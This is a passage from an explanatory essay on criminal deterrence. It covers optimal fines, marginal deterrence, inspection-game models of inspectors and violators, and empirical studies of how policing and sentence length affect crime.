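How far below the maximum a government should set the fine therefore depends on how much detection costs. If detection were free, the best policy would be to catch every offender and fine each one exactly the harm they did, so that no one faced any risk. Polinsky and Shavell use this to show that the best fine is below the maximum when detection is cheap enough and people are not too poor. If detection is expensive and people mind risk only a little, the maximum may still be best.

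The argument for the maximum fine still holds if the ministry fines only factories that fall short of a clear standard, and the threat is strong enough that every factory meets it. No factory then bears the risk of a fine. The argument is weaker if inspectors sometimes fine factories that have met the standard.

### Leaving a reason to stop

Stigler's objection concerns people who can choose among several offences. If the state executes people for minor assault as well as for murder, someone who has committed an assault faces no greater penalty for killing. If it cuts off a thief's hand for stealing five dollars, the thief, in Stigler's words, "had just as well take $5,000". He used the term "marginal deterrence" for the additional deterrence that comes from punishing a larger crime more severely.

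For example, suppose the fine for any illegal discharge is $1 million and inspectors catch one in 200, so the expected fine is $5,000 regardless of the quantity. A factory can save $6,000 by dumping one tonne of waste or $9,000 by dumping ten. Its expected profit is $1,000 from the small discharge and $4,000 from the large one, so it dumps ten tonnes.

The ministry could reduce the fine for one tonne to $300,000. The factory would then make an expected $4,500 from the small discharge and would choose that. But the earlier expected fine of $5,000 had deterred other factories that could save only $3,000 by dumping a tonne, and these would now start dumping. Marginal deterrence therefore reduces the worst offences but increases the number of minor ones.

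Alternatively, the ministry could leave both fines at $1 million and search harder for large discharges. If it caught one in 100 of them, the expected fine for dumping ten tonnes would be $10,000, more than the factory could save. Stigler thought that states pursue larger crimes more tenaciously and also punish them more heavily. Searching harder for large discharges keeps the maximum fine but gives up some of the savings on detection that justified it.

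### Wrongful punishment and reluctant courts

Courts sometimes punish the wrong person. Stigler observed that this encourages crime, because it reduces the benefit of obeying the law. Suppose 10 per cent of factories that discharge waste pay a $50,000 fine, but so do 2 per cent of those that don't. The expected fine is $5,000 for the guilty and $1,000 for the innocent, so discharging adds only $4,000 to a factory's expected fines.

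If the ministry multiplies the fine by ten and both probabilities fall to a tenth, that difference and the average total that innocent factories pay stay the same. But a few innocent factories now lose $500,000 each, which could close them. Stigler counted the loss of public confidence in law enforcement among the harms of such mistakes.

High penalties may make juries less willing to convict, according to the economist James Andreoni's *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines* (1991), which Polinsky and Shavell cite. A juror who thinks that convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one should convict only if at least 90 per cent sure of guilt. If a heavier penalty raises that ratio to 27, the juror needs to be more than 96 per cent sure, and will acquit some guilty defendants whom they would have convicted before.

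The probability of punishment then depends on the penalty, so the government can't choose the two independently. If tripling a fine reduced the conviction rate at trial from 60 per cent to less than 20 per cent, the expected fine would fall. The government could try to compensate by gathering stronger evidence, but that costs money. Becker had already acknowledged that reluctant judges and juries could make moderate penalties the cheapest option, even for offenders who dislike risk. Heavy penalties also give offenders a reason to spend more on avoiding detection, and Polinsky and Shavell cite a 1990 article by Malik on this point.

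Given these objections, a government cannot safely assume that it can cut detection by nine-tenths and multiply the penalty by ten without changing anything else. The objections provide no general formula for the right penalty, and their importance varies with the offence. Only the wealth limit always applies to fines.

### When the inspector responds

The discussion so far has assumed that the government chooses the chance of catching violators. But in many agencies, individual inspectors decide whom to visit, and they may visit less often if they expect to find nothing. In *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, Tsebelis (1989) argued that this behavior overturns the usual conclusion about penalties.

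Tsebelis, a political scientist, used the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for the mistake of treating an opponent who reacts as if they were a fixed risk like the weather. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella can treat the chance of rain as given, because the weather does not respond to umbrellas. A driver deciding whether to speed cannot treat the chance of being caught as given, because police officers respond to how much people speed.

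An inspection game models the second kind of problem. A factory owner chooses whether to violate the rule, and at the same time an inspector chooses whether to visit. The owner gains g from an undetected violation, but if caught loses the gain and pays the penalty f. A violation does harm h. A visit costs the inspector c and always reveals a violation if there is one. Catching a violation is worth b to the inspector, perhaps because it allows a clean-up or earns a promotion, and b is greater than c.

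| | Owner violates | Owner complies |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector visits | Owner: −f. Inspector: b − c − h | Owner: 0. Inspector: −c |
| Inspector stays away | Owner: g. Inspector: −h | Owner: 0. Inspector: 0 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the inspector always visits, the owner complies. If the owner always complies, visiting wastes money, so the inspector stays away. The owner then violates, which makes a visit worthwhile again. A goalkeeper and a penalty taker have the same problem, since the goalkeeper wants to dive to the side the kicker picks and the kicker wants to shoot to the side the goalkeeper leaves open.

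In a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour, both sides act unpredictably. Each acts with a probability that leaves the other indifferent between its two options.

The owner is indifferent when the probability of a visit equals the break-even probability from the previous section, g/(g + f). Now let q be the probability of a violation. A visit costs c and has a probability q of producing a catch worth b, so the inspector is indifferent when

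qb = c

This gives q = c/b. The penalty f does not appear in this formula, so in equilibrium a higher penalty leaves the rate of violation unchanged. It only reduces the number of inspections.

Suppose g is 100, c is 10 and b is 50.

| | Inspection rate | Violation rate | Chance of an undetected violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 50 | 67% | 20% | 6.7% |
| Penalty of 400 | 20% | 20% | 16% |
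| Penalty of 50, visits cost 5 instead of 10 | 67% | 10% | 3.3% |

When the penalty rises from 50 to 400, owners who still face a 67 per cent inspection rate expect to lose 233 from a violation, so they stop. Inspectors then find nothing and cut back their visits. Once the inspection rate drops below 20 per cent, owners expect to gain from violating again, and they resume until inspections are worthwhile again. Violations are as common as before, but inspectors miss more of them.

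Cheaper inspections and larger rewards for catching violators both reduce violations, because they make inspectors willing to visit even when few owners break the rules. A larger gain g from violating leads to more inspections, and a larger penalty leads to fewer, but neither changes the violation rate.

Tsebelis's result depends on b being unrelated to f. If the inspecting agency keeps the fines it collects, a heavier fine also makes a catch more valuable. With b equal to f, the violation rate in the example falls from 10/50, or 20 per cent, when the fine is 50 to 10/400, or 2.5 per cent, when the fine is 400. *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (2016) similarly argues that Tsebelis's conclusion is misleading because the players' payoffs are not independent, particularly in tax evasion. Another revision of the game, *Does Punishment Matter?*, draws mainly on British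 criminal justice research and finds that severity may affect offending, though less reliably than measures such as rewards for people who obey the law.

### Committing to an inspection rate

The paradox also depends on the inspector being free to cut back inspections once violations fall. The problem goes away if the inspector can announce a binding inspection rate before the other party decides what to do. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) calls this inspector leadership.

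In the example with a penalty of 50, suppose the inspector commits to visiting slightly more than 67 per cent of the time. The owner would then expect to lose money by violating, so he complies. If each violation does harm of 100, the inspector's expected cost falls from 20 per period in the original game to about 6.7, all of it spent on visits. A penalty of 400 reduces this cost to about 2, because the inspector need only visit slightly more than 20 per cent of the time. A heavier penalty is useful again because it makes full compliance cheaper, much as in Becker's model.

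*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) proves a general version of this result, building on Michael Maschler's work in the 1960s. The result applies only if the inspector, at the chosen rate, prefers compliance to violations. An inspector who cared only about a bonus for each catch would prefer violations, and would do best by visiting slightly less than 67 per cent of the time so that violations continued.

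The commitment is hard to keep in practice. If it works, every visit finds nothing, and both the inspector and the funder will be tempted to skip the next one. Von Stengel suggests letting a roulette wheel or similar device decide when to inspect, with odds that the other party can verify. A law that fixes the inspection rate might also work, as might employing inspectors whose salaries the agency has to pay anyway. The commitment can affect the other party's decision only if they know about it. In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992), the inspector tells the inspected party the procedures beforehand, and the inspected party complies under reasonable assumptions.

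Commitment works less well when the number of inspections is limited and the other party can count them, because even a fully credible schedule deters only until the inspections run out. Suppose an inspector can make only one visit in four months, and the owner wants to commit a single violation, for which the penalty equals the gain. In von Stengel's solution, the inspector should give each of the first three months a 20 per cent chance of the visit and the last month a 40 per cent chance. The owner complies until the visit happens. But there is a 60 per cent chance that it happens in the first three months, and the owner can then violate safely the next month because no further visit is possible.

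### The inspection game in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments can test whether people behave as the equilibrium predicts. *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut, 2009) introduced a design for such tests. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) reported two experiments with 196 people in Leipzig.

Participants first earned money in a quiz. Half then became potential thieves and half inspectors, and kept these roles for 30 rounds. In each round the computer formed new groups of two potential thieves and two inspectors. Each potential thief could steal from the other, gaining 5 points while the victim lost 10. Each inspector could pay 5 points to check one potential thief, and received 10 for discovering a theft. The penalty for a detected theft was 6 points in half the rounds and 25 in the other half. One experiment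 began with the light penalty and the other with the heavy penalty.

Unlike the factory owner above, thieves kept the stolen points when caught, so the predicted inspection rate was the gain divided by the penalty. It should have fallen from 83 per cent under the light penalty to 20 per cent under the heavy one, while the theft rate stayed at 50 per cent. In fact, the heavier penalty reduced both rates. Under the light penalty, inspectors checked less often than predicted and theft was above 50 per cent. Under the heavy penalty, they checked more often than predicted and theft was below 50 per cent.

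Inspectors therefore responded in the direction Tsebelis expected, but not by enough to cancel the effect on thieves. Rauhut and Junker attribute this to limits on people's ability to reason about each other's choices, an idea they explored with computer simulations. On their account, heavier punishment deters crime because people are less rational than the theory assumes. The experiment is a fair test of the paradox because the inspectors' reward did not depend on the size of the penalty. But it lasted only 30 rounds, and inspectors with more experience might inspect even less.

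*Inducing Good Behaviour*, by Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, reports a second experiment, which compared fines for low-effort workers with bonuses for high-effort workers. Fines worked better, and the joint earnings of employers and workers were 19 per cent higher with fines. According to the published version, *Encouraging compliance* (2014), standard theory predicts that fines will deter violations in this game and that bonuses will encourage them. That would follow if employers receive the fines and pay the bonuses, since fines then make inspections more profitable and bonuses make them less so. The success of fines therefore supports the equilibrium theory in this case and is not evidence against Tsebelis, although it contradicts the simple claim that penalties never matter.

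In a more recent experiment, *Opening the Black Box*, Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026) put 675 people into groups of three, in which one person could take 1,500 points intended for the German Red Cross. Another member, the enforcer, chose a detection probability between 25 and 85 per cent, and higher probabilities cost more. The penalty ranged from 100 to 1,900 points, and anyone caught also lost the points they had taken. When a participant rather than a computer had chosen the penalty, enforcers chose more detection at higher penalties rather than less.

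This differed slightly from the inspection game because enforcers received no money for catching anyone. They may have been trying to protect the donation. Enforcers also have a practical reason to spend little on detection when the penalty is very low. With a penalty of 100 points, a risk-neutral, purely selfish person would take the money unless the chance of being caught was above 94 per cent, which was higher than any enforcer could choose. With a penalty of 1,300 points, the threshold fell to 55 per cent.

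Potential takers knew the penalty but not the chance of detection, so Friehe and colleagues paid them for guessing that chance correctly. On average, they expected the same chance whatever the penalty. The extra monitoring at higher penalties caught more of those who took the money, but it could not have deterred anyone who did not expect it.

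## What studies of policing and sentencing found

Governments choose policing and sentences partly in response to crime, so to measure their effects on crime, researchers look for cases where policing or sentences changed for some other reason. Most of these studies find that visible police reduce crime and that lengthening an already long prison sentence reduces it only slightly, though some results conflict with this.

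### Cause, effect and confinement

Cities with a lot of crime tend to hire a lot of police, so a researcher who only compares cities may conclude that police have no effect on crime, or even cause it. *Do Police Reduce Crime?* (Di Tella and Schargrodsky, 2004) cites a 1988 survey of 22 papers, 18 of which found either more crime where there were more police or no relationship between the two.

Studies of sentencing also have to separate deterrence from what criminologists call incapacitation. Burglars cannot burgle houses while they are in prison, so a longer sentence can reduce crime even if it deters nobody. Suppose a state doubles the sentence for burglary from one year to two, and burglaries fall by 10 per cent over the next three years. Some people may have decided not to burgle, but others were still in prison when they would otherwise have been free. For penalties that confine nobody,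 such as fines or trade sanctions, only deterrence matters.

In *Deterrence* (2017), Nagin dismisses most early research on two grounds. Studies from the 1960s and 1970s compared American states but could not show whether punishment affected crime or crime affected punishment. Studies from the 1990s followed states over time, but most related crime to the number of prisoners per head. That number depends on both how many offenders the courts imprison and for how long, so these studies could not show whether certainty or severity made the difference.

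Sudden changes in policing are more informative if crime did not cause them. Nagin gives the example of occupied Denmark, where the Germans arrested all the police in September 1944. Robbery and other street crime then rose sharply, while fraud, which visible police do less to prevent, changed less.

### Guards on the streets of Buenos Aires

On 18 July 1994 a bomb destroyed the main Jewish centre in Buenos Aires and killed 85 people. A week later the Argentine government posted police around the clock at more than 270 Jewish and Muslim institutions. It chose these places because terrorists might attack them, so Di Tella and Schargrodsky could study a change in policing that ordinary crime had not caused.

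The study used police records of car thefts from April to December 1994 on 876 blocks in three neighbourhoods, 37 of which contained a protected institution. The records were fairly complete, because car owners needed a police report to claim on their insurance. Before the attack, thefts were about as common on the protected blocks as elsewhere. Afterwards, the guards reduced thefts on the protected blocks by an estimated 0.081 per block per month, which is 75 per cent of the 0.108 average on blocks more than two blocks from a guard. Thefts did not fall on blocks one or two away from a guard.

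Incapacitation is unlikely to explain such a local effect. If the guards had worked by sending thieves to prison, thefts should also have fallen on the surrounding blocks. Di Tella and Schargrodsky therefore interpret the result as deterrence, although a guard who can interrupt a theft also makes it less likely to succeed.

They also roughly estimated the elasticity of theft with respect to police presence. One neighbourhood had about 47 officers on duty at any time for 153 blocks, or 0.31 per block. A permanent guard raised this to 1, an increase of 223 per cent. Dividing the 75 per cent fall in theft by this increase gives an elasticity of −0.33. If only 60 per cent of the officers on duty were on patrol, the elasticity is −0.17.

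In *Do Police Reduce Crime?*, Donohue, Ho and Leahy (2013) reanalysed Di Tella and Schargrodsky's data and doubted that theft had fallen overall. Thieves may have moved to nearby streets, other blocks may have lost police, and a parking ban outside the protected buildings left fewer cars to steal. Di Tella and Schargrodsky had estimated that the ban covered 11 per cent of the parking space on those blocks, too little to explain their result, but Donohue and colleagues were less sure how much it covered.

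The study compared 21 protected blocks with others in the same neighbourhood that had identical theft records before the attack. Thefts rose by 0.061 per month on blocks within three blocks of a guard, while protected blocks and more distant ones did not differ significantly. But 15 of the 21 protected blocks had no recorded thefts before the attack, so thefts there could not fall.

Thieves moving around the corner also can't easily explain an increase this large. Thefts rose by about 13 a month across the nearby blocks in the comparison, but Di Tella and Schargrodsky estimate that the guards prevented only about three a month on all 37 protected blocks. Most of the increase must have had another cause, such as thinner policing or chance. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that a visible guard keeps thieves off a block, but not that guards reduced theft across the city.

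### Hiring more police

City governments usually decide how many officers to employ rather than which blocks to guard. In *Are U.S. Cities Underpoliced?*, Chalfin and McCrary (2015) studied how the number of officers affected crime in 242 American cities from 1960 to 2010. They argue that earlier studies underestimated the effect of police largely because the data were poor. In 2003, for example, the FBI's figures showed New York with 28,614 officers, a quarter fewer than the year before, while the department's own documents showed 36,700.

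Errors in recorded police numbers make the effect of police on crime look smaller than it is. Many of the recorded changes never happened, so crime did not respond to them. Chalfin and McCrary compared the FBI's figures with a separate Census Bureau survey and relied on the changes that appeared in both. Their estimates are about four times as large as conventional ones. A one per cent rise in police numbers goes with a fall of 0.34 per cent in violent crime and 0.17 per cent in property crime. Murder falls by 0.67 per cent, with a margin of error from about 0.2 to 1.15 per cent.

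This method corrects the errors but not reverse causation. Chalfin and McCrary argue that if cities still hire police in anticipation of crime, their estimates are too low. The estimates also combine deterrence with incapacitation, since extra officers may arrest more people. McCrary (2018) said the research needed to address, among other questions, which effect the police elasticity captures.

*Police Force Size and Civilian Race* (Chalfin, Hansen and colleagues, 2022) studied U.S. cities from 1981 to 2018 using two methods, one based on two sets of police figures and the other on federal grants that paid for new officers. The two methods gave similar results. Each additional officer prevented between 0.06 and 0.1 homicides a year, or one for every 10 to 17 officers hired. Relative to population, the reduction was twice as large for Black victims as for white victims.

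Arrests for serious crimes fell as police forces grew. If extra officers had reduced crime mainly by locking up more people for serious crimes, those arrests should have risen, at least initially. The fall suggests that much of the reduction in crime came from deterrence. But larger forces made more arrests for minor offences such as drug possession and liquor violations, with 7 to 22 more for each additional officer. These arrests disproportionately affected Black residents.

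### What officers do

A police force can also change how much time its officers spend in a particular place. In *Police presence, rapid response rates, and crime prevention* (2021), the economist Sarit Weisburd used the locations of Dallas patrol cars throughout 2009 to estimate how police presence affects crime. Officers sometimes left their assigned areas to answer emergency calls, which reduced police presence for reasons unrelated to crime there. A 10 per cent reduction in presence led to a 7 per cent increase in crime in the area they had left.

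Not every such study finds an effect. A research brief published by the Cato Institute describes a policy of extra patrols that officers followed closely and researchers tracked by GPS. Crime did not fall, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out an effect even half as large as the one in Buenos Aires. Extra patrols may therefore reduce crime less than a permanent guard does, even if both count as more policing.

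The results are more consistent when police concentrate on the places with the most crime. In Minneapolis, 3 per cent of addresses and intersections accounted for half of all calls to the police. Lawrence Sherman and David Weisburd randomly chose some of these "hot spots" to receive about twice as much patrol as the others. Nagin reports that calls about crime fell by 6 to 13 per cent. Of nine evaluations of hot-spot policing covered in a later review, seven found significant reductions in crime, and none found that much crime had moved to the surrounding area.

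Nagin distinguishes between police as "sentinels", whose presence discourages a crime before it happens, and as "apprehension agents", who catch people afterwards. He thinks most deterrence comes from sentinels. There is limited evidence that catching offenders deters others. Studies did not find that police caught more people when they responded faster to emergency calls, perhaps because most victims call well after the offender has left. Better investigations probably do not raise the risk of arrest much either.

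The policing studies mostly measure the effect of officers whom potential offenders can see and who might stop them. They provide much less evidence about methods that identify a violator weeks later, although in Becker's model both visible officers and later identification increase the probability of being caught.

### Longer sentences

In Florida, as in most American states, a person who commits a crime before turning 18 normally goes to a juvenile court. From 18, they go to an adult court, which punishes much more heavily. Maturity, wages and opportunities for crime change gradually with age, so a sudden drop in offending at 18 would be a response to the heavier punishment.

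Lee and McCrary (2009), in *The Deterrence Effect of Prison*, looked for a drop in offending at the 18th birthday among 64,073 people whom Florida police had arrested at least once before they turned 17. They used exact dates of birth and offence, and counted only serious crimes because police might overlook minor ones by juveniles. Weekly data also let them separate deterrence from incapacitation. Over a year, offending might fall because more 18-year-olds than 17-year-olds were in prison, but this cannot explain a drop right at the birthday.

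At 18, the chance that an arrest led to a formal adult prosecution rose from about 20 per cent to between 60 and 70 per cent, and the expected sentence rose by about 230 per cent. Lee and McCrary found that the odds of offending fell by about 2 per cent, which was not statistically distinguishable from no change, and they could rule out a fall of 11 per cent or more. Even an 11 per cent fall would imply an elasticity of only −0.048. The largest elasticity possible in their model of how offenders weigh future punishment was −0.13.

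Young people may not have known how much the penalty had changed. Nagin describes a study by the economist Randi Hjalmarsson, who used a national survey of American youths. Young men raised their estimate of the chance of jail for stealing a car by only 5.2 percentage points on average when they reached the age of adult responsibility in their state. Hjalmarsson found no convincing evidence that they committed fewer crimes afterward.

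From 1994, California's "three strikes" law threatened adults who had two convictions for serious or violent felonies with at least 25 years in prison for any further felony. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok compared released prisoners who had two such convictions with others who had also been tried twice for such crimes but whose second conviction was for a lesser offence. The two groups were similar in age, race and time served, but they faced different sentences for another felony. Because everyone in both groups had left prison, incapacitation could not explain a difference in arrests.

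According to Astral Codex Ten's *Prison And Crime*, police arrested 48 per cent of the one-strike group each year and 40 per cent of the two-strike group, a rate 17 per cent lower. Helland and Tabarrok found the same pattern in Texas, which had a similar law, but not in states without one. The law therefore deterred crime, but it did so by raising the expected sentence from about five years to more than twenty. Each extra year reduced crime by about 1 per cent. Lee and McCrary put the elasticity at about −0.07.

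A study by Radha Iyengar found a somewhat larger response. Offending fell by 16 per cent among people with one strike, for whom the law doubled the next sentence, and by 29 per cent among those with two. Lee and McCrary calculate an elasticity of around −0.10 from these results.

Under Project Exile, in Richmond, Virginia, prosecutors sent people with a felony record who committed gun crimes to federal courts, which imposed far longer sentences than the state's courts. Nagin reports that Steven Raphael and Jens Ludwig found no apparent deterrent effect when they compared Richmond with cities that had had similar trends in gun homicide, and adults with juveniles within Richmond.

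### Evidence that heavier penalties work

In a 1998 study of American states, Steven Levitt found a much larger response to severity. Between 1978 and 1993, punishment per crime fell by 20 per cent for juveniles and rose by 60 per cent for adults. Juvenile violent crime rose by 107 per cent, twice as much as adult violent crime. Lee and McCrary calculate that Levitt's estimates imply an elasticity of −0.40. But Levitt used annual data, so some of this response may be incapacitation rather than deterrence. In Florida, people arrested just after turning 18 committed fewer new crimes within 30 days than those arrested just before, probably because more of them were locked up.

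A 2006 Italian pardon provides better evidence. The government released many prisoners early, but anyone re-arrested within five years and sentenced to more than two years would also serve the time left on their old sentence. A prisoner who had served three years of a four-year sentence by the time of the pardon therefore faced one extra year for a serious new crime, while one who had served two years of the same sentence faced two extra years.

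Francesco Drago, Roberto Galbiati and Pietro Vertova compared people with similar original sentences but different amounts of time remaining. Lee and McCrary report that the results imply an elasticity of −0.74 after seven months, which is larger in magnitude than most estimates for police. The elasticity after 12 months was about −0.45.

The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving points out that the prisoner with the smaller threat in the example had also spent an extra year in an overcrowded Italian prison. If prison makes people more likely to offend, the comparison would exaggerate the effect of the threat. This is plausible, because Nagin and two colleagues concluded from an earlier review that prison has no effect on reoffending or slightly increases it, compared with punishments such as probation. The pardon study is still evidence that more severe punishment deters crime, but −0.74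 may overstate the effect.

Drunk driving provides a clearer case. In a 2015 paper, Benjamin Hansen examined more than 500,000 breath tests from Washington State. Drivers with a blood alcohol level of 0.08 per cent or more faced punishment for drunk driving, and those at 0.15 or above faced heavier minimum penalties. Drivers just above and just below each limit were otherwise much alike, because drivers could not precisely control their readings.

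Drivers with a blood alcohol level just above 0.08 were 2 percentage points less likely than those just below it to be caught drunk driving again over the next four years, a reduction of 17 per cent. Crossing 0.15 reduced repeat offending by a further percentage point, or 9 per cent. For a first offence, crossing the higher limit raised the minimum jail term from one day to two and the loss of the driver's licence from 90 days to a year. These penalties are small compared with those under three strikes, but their effect on reoffending was roughly similar in size.

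Police had already stopped and tested all the drivers in Hansen's study, so the results concern the effect of experiencing a punishment and knowing that the next one will be worse. Licence suspensions may also have kept some drivers off the road. Since the study compared tested drivers on both sides of each limit, the results reflect what happened after the test and cannot be explained by a difference in the chance of being caught the first time.

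A randomised experiment on unpaid court fines supports the same conclusion. David Weisburd, Tomer Einat and Matt Kowalski found that people were much more likely to pay when they faced an imminent threat of jail, even for a short time, an effect they called "the miracle of the cells". Nagin takes the result as a reminder that certainty deters only if something unpleasant follows. He infers that lengthening a short sentence deters more than lengthening a long one. If so, Hansen's findings and the Florida and California results are compatible.

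### Swift, certain and mild punishment

Judges in Hawaii tried to make punishment faster and more certain without making it more severe. People on probation serve their sentence outside prison if they follow rules such as staying off drugs and keeping appointments. Under ordinary probation, officers often overlooked many violations before asking a judge for a long prison term. Hawaii's Opportunity Probation with Enforcement, or HOPE, replaced this with frequent random drug tests and a few days in jail almost immediately after each violation. A judge explained the rules to each person beforehand.

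In 2009, Angela Hawken and Mark Kleiman evaluated HOPE in a randomised trial of 493 people. After a year, police had arrested 21 per cent of the HOPE group for new crimes, compared with 47 per cent of those on ordinary probation. The HOPE group failed 13 per cent of their drug tests, while the other group failed 46 per cent, and spent about half as many days in prison. The programme seemed to show that a mild punishment could work very well if it was prompt and reliable.

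A larger trial did not repeat this success. Pamela Lattimore and colleagues randomly assigned more than 1,500 people in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas to a version of HOPE or to ordinary probation. In 2016 they reported that HOPE had not significantly reduced arrests overall. They rated the four sites' delivery of the programme as very good to excellent, so poor delivery is not an obvious explanation.

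The larger trial deserves more weight because it covered four different places and three times as many people. It is particularly relevant to whether a penalty follows detection, the last step of certainty, because HOPE made jail a much more reliable response to a known violation. However, HOPE promised quick jail terms for breaking probation rules, and the trial's main measure was arrests for new crimes, so the threat could have improved compliance with the rules without deterring new crimes.

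Nagin also questions the case for celerity, or swift punishment, noting that researchers have studied speed far less than certainty or severity and that its effect is unclear even in theory. People always gain by paying a fine later, but someone facing prison may prefer to get it over with.

### What the reviews conclude

In 2013 and again in 2017, Nagin drew a narrower conclusion than the common claim that certainty matters more than severity. He wrote that what deters more effectively is "the certainty of apprehension, and not the severity of the ensuing legal consequence". In his view, research on police and on perceptions of risk does not address whether making imprisonment more likely after arrest deters crime. What happens after arrest may still deter crime, and Hansen's results suggest that it sometimes does.

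Chalfin and McCrary (2017), in *Criminal Deterrence*, reviewed about twenty years of economic research and called the evidence for deterrence mixed. They found considerable evidence that crime responds to police and to attractive legal jobs, but far less that it responds to the severity of punishment. The finding about police is not direct evidence about the probability of punishment, because police can affect crime in several ways.

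Before either review, *Criminal Deterrence and Sentence Severity* (von Hirsch, Bottoms and colleagues, 1999) had found a link between certainty of punishment and lower crime, and a considerably weaker link for severity, in research that included many British studies.

Recent work has not overturned these conclusions. Tyler (2025), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, concludes that the perceived chance of punishment matters most, then its speed, then its severity. Doleac (2025), in *What Really Works Against Youth Crime?*, writes that the length of a sentence matters far less than whether punishment is swift and certain, especially for teenagers. The claim about swiftness is less secure than the one about certainty, because HOPE failed in four states. Doleac (2026), in *Encouraging Desistance from Crime*, reviews ways to stop offenders from reoffending and still refers readers to the 2013 and 2017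 reviews for deterrence in the general population.

In *Getting Deterrence Right* (Cambridge University Press, 2025), which introduces their new book, the criminologist Dan Mears and a co-author argue that most research misses how certainty, severity and celerity interact. The earlier algebra supports them in principle, since a given rise in the chance of being caught adds more to the expected punishment when the penalty is heavier. The studies above mostly change one of the three factors, so they provide little evidence on whether its effect would differ if the others were higher or lower.

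### Equal percentages and equal spending

Most of these studies estimate elasticities, so a reader can compare the effects of equal percentage changes in police and sentences. But the published figures can mislead when the change was large. Police presence in Buenos Aires more than tripled. If each one per cent rise had cut theft by the published 0.33 per cent, theft would have fallen by about a third, but it fell by three-quarters. The last column below gives the constant elasticity that would produce each observed effect.

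| Change | Published elasticity | Constant elasticity that fits the whole change |
|---|---|---|
| Police guard on a block, Buenos Aires | −0.17 to −0.33 | −0.8 to −1.2 |
| Police presence, Dallas | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Police numbers, American cities, violent crime | −0.34 | Same, as the changes were mostly small |
| Adult courts at 18, Florida | No larger than −0.05 | No larger than −0.09 |
| Three strikes, California | −0.07 | About −0.15 |

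The recalculation raises the estimates for both police and sentences and leaves their order largely unchanged. Police have the larger effect in these cases, although the Italian estimates for sentences, −0.45 to −0.74, fall well within the range of those for police.

Even this compares sentences with the number of police, not with the chance of being caught. If hiring 10 per cent more officers raises that chance by only 5 per cent, the elasticity of crime with respect to the chance of being caught is twice the published elasticity with respect to police numbers. The chance of being caught is hard to measure because the number of arrests per reported crime leaves out every crime that someone abandoned as too risky.

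Equal percentage changes in certainty and severity may also cost very different amounts. Durlauf and Nagin compare the two by holding the expected sentence constant and counting the costs of police and prisons separately. Suppose a state has 1,000 burglaries a year, catches 10 per cent of the burglars and imprisons each for 60 months. If it instead caught 12 per cent and imprisoned each for 50 months, the expected sentence would still be six months per burglary. If burglaries then fell to 950, the total time served would fall from 6,000 months to 5,700. The state would prevent 50 burglaries and save 5 per cent of its prison costs, and could weigh both benefits against the cost of the extra police.

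No study described here tested the same sum spent on police in one place and on longer sentences in another, but there are separate estimates for each. Chalfin and McCrary calculated that an extra dollar spent on American police in 2010 would have saved victims about $1.63. This estimate depends heavily on murder, which makes up 60 per cent of their estimated cost of crime, and the effect of police on murder is uncertain. Astral Codex Ten reports that three-strikes sentencing costs about $150,000 in incarceration for each crime deterred, a poor return unless the crime is very serious. That figure leaves out crimes prevented by confinement, but long sentences also keep people in prison as they age and become less likely to reoffend. Nagin cites a federal study in which released prisoners aged 40 or over were 56 per cent less likely to be re-arrested for violence within three years than those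 aged 24 or under.

Policing, too, can cost more than the losses it prevents. The Buenos Aires guards cost about $3,400 per block each month and prevented car thefts worth about $680. This does not mean that the policy was a mistake, because the guards were there to stop terrorists.

Nagin recommends moving money from prisons to police. This is difficult in the United States because cities pay for most police and states pay for most prisons. Hahn (2025), in *Certainty as a foundation for justice*, describes a mayor who must reduce crime with a shrinking budget and cannot count on federal help. The city would have to pay for extra officers, while much of any saving from shorter sentences would go to the state.

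Some programmes increase both the certainty and the severity of punishment for a small group of people. In Boston's Operation Ceasefire, police met members of violent youth gangs and warned them that if any member committed serious violence, the authorities would use every legal means against the whole gang, including prosecution for unrelated drug offences. *Focused deterrence can reduce crime*, a review of 50 evaluations of such programmes, found that crime was 23 per cent lower in the groups that received them. Nine of the evaluations were randomised trials. The results cannot show how much each part of a programme contributed, because these programmes usually change the chance of punishment, its severity and what offenders know about it, and often offer social services too.

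## Why longer sentences add little deterrence

In Becker's model, offenders who like risk or who lose their gains on conviction respond more to the chance of being caught than to the penalty. Researchers have proposed several other reasons why longer sentences deter so little. Some would apply to any violator, while others would apply only to violators who are badly informed, impatient or impulsive.

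### What offenders know

A longer sentence can deter only people who know about it. *Criminal Discount Factors and Deterrence* (Mastrobuoni and Rivers, 2016) cites a 1968 California study in which 62 per cent of prisoners knew the maximum penalties for various serious crimes, compared with 25 per cent of other people. Many of the prisoners had presumably learned the penalties when they were sentenced.

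In August 2007 France introduced minimum sentences for people convicted of the same or a similar offence twice within five years. Ouss and Philippe (2024), in *Are mandatory minimum sentences an effective tool to prevent recidivism?*, found that the average total sentence for this group, including probation, rose from 230 days to 430. They compared the group with people the law did not cover because their offences were of different kinds, such as a theft after a drug offence. The press covered the law heavily, but the targeted group committed no fewer offences in the months after it took effect. Few of them can have understood the law, since only 15 per cent of television reports and 5 per cent of newspaper articles on it mentioned its narrow definition of a repeat offender.

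People sentenced under the law did understand it. In the four years after their release, they committed 11 per cent fewer of the offences it covered, relative to the comparison group, and about as many other offences. If longer prison stays had simply reformed them, both kinds of offence should have fallen. *Learning by offending*, a journal article on the same reform, adds that this knowledge did not spread easily to other people.

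Ignorance of penalties cannot be the whole explanation, because people also misjudge their chance of being caught. *Reassessing the missing link in general deterrence research* (2022) found that people's perceptions of the certainty, severity and swiftness of punishment all matched reality poorly. But people may notice changes in enforcement, such as more police on the street, more easily than changes in the penal code, which few people read. Apel (2022) concludes in *Sanctions, Perceptions, and Crime* that people know the legal penalties imperfectly but respond to changes in enforcement, especially of rules that affect them personally.

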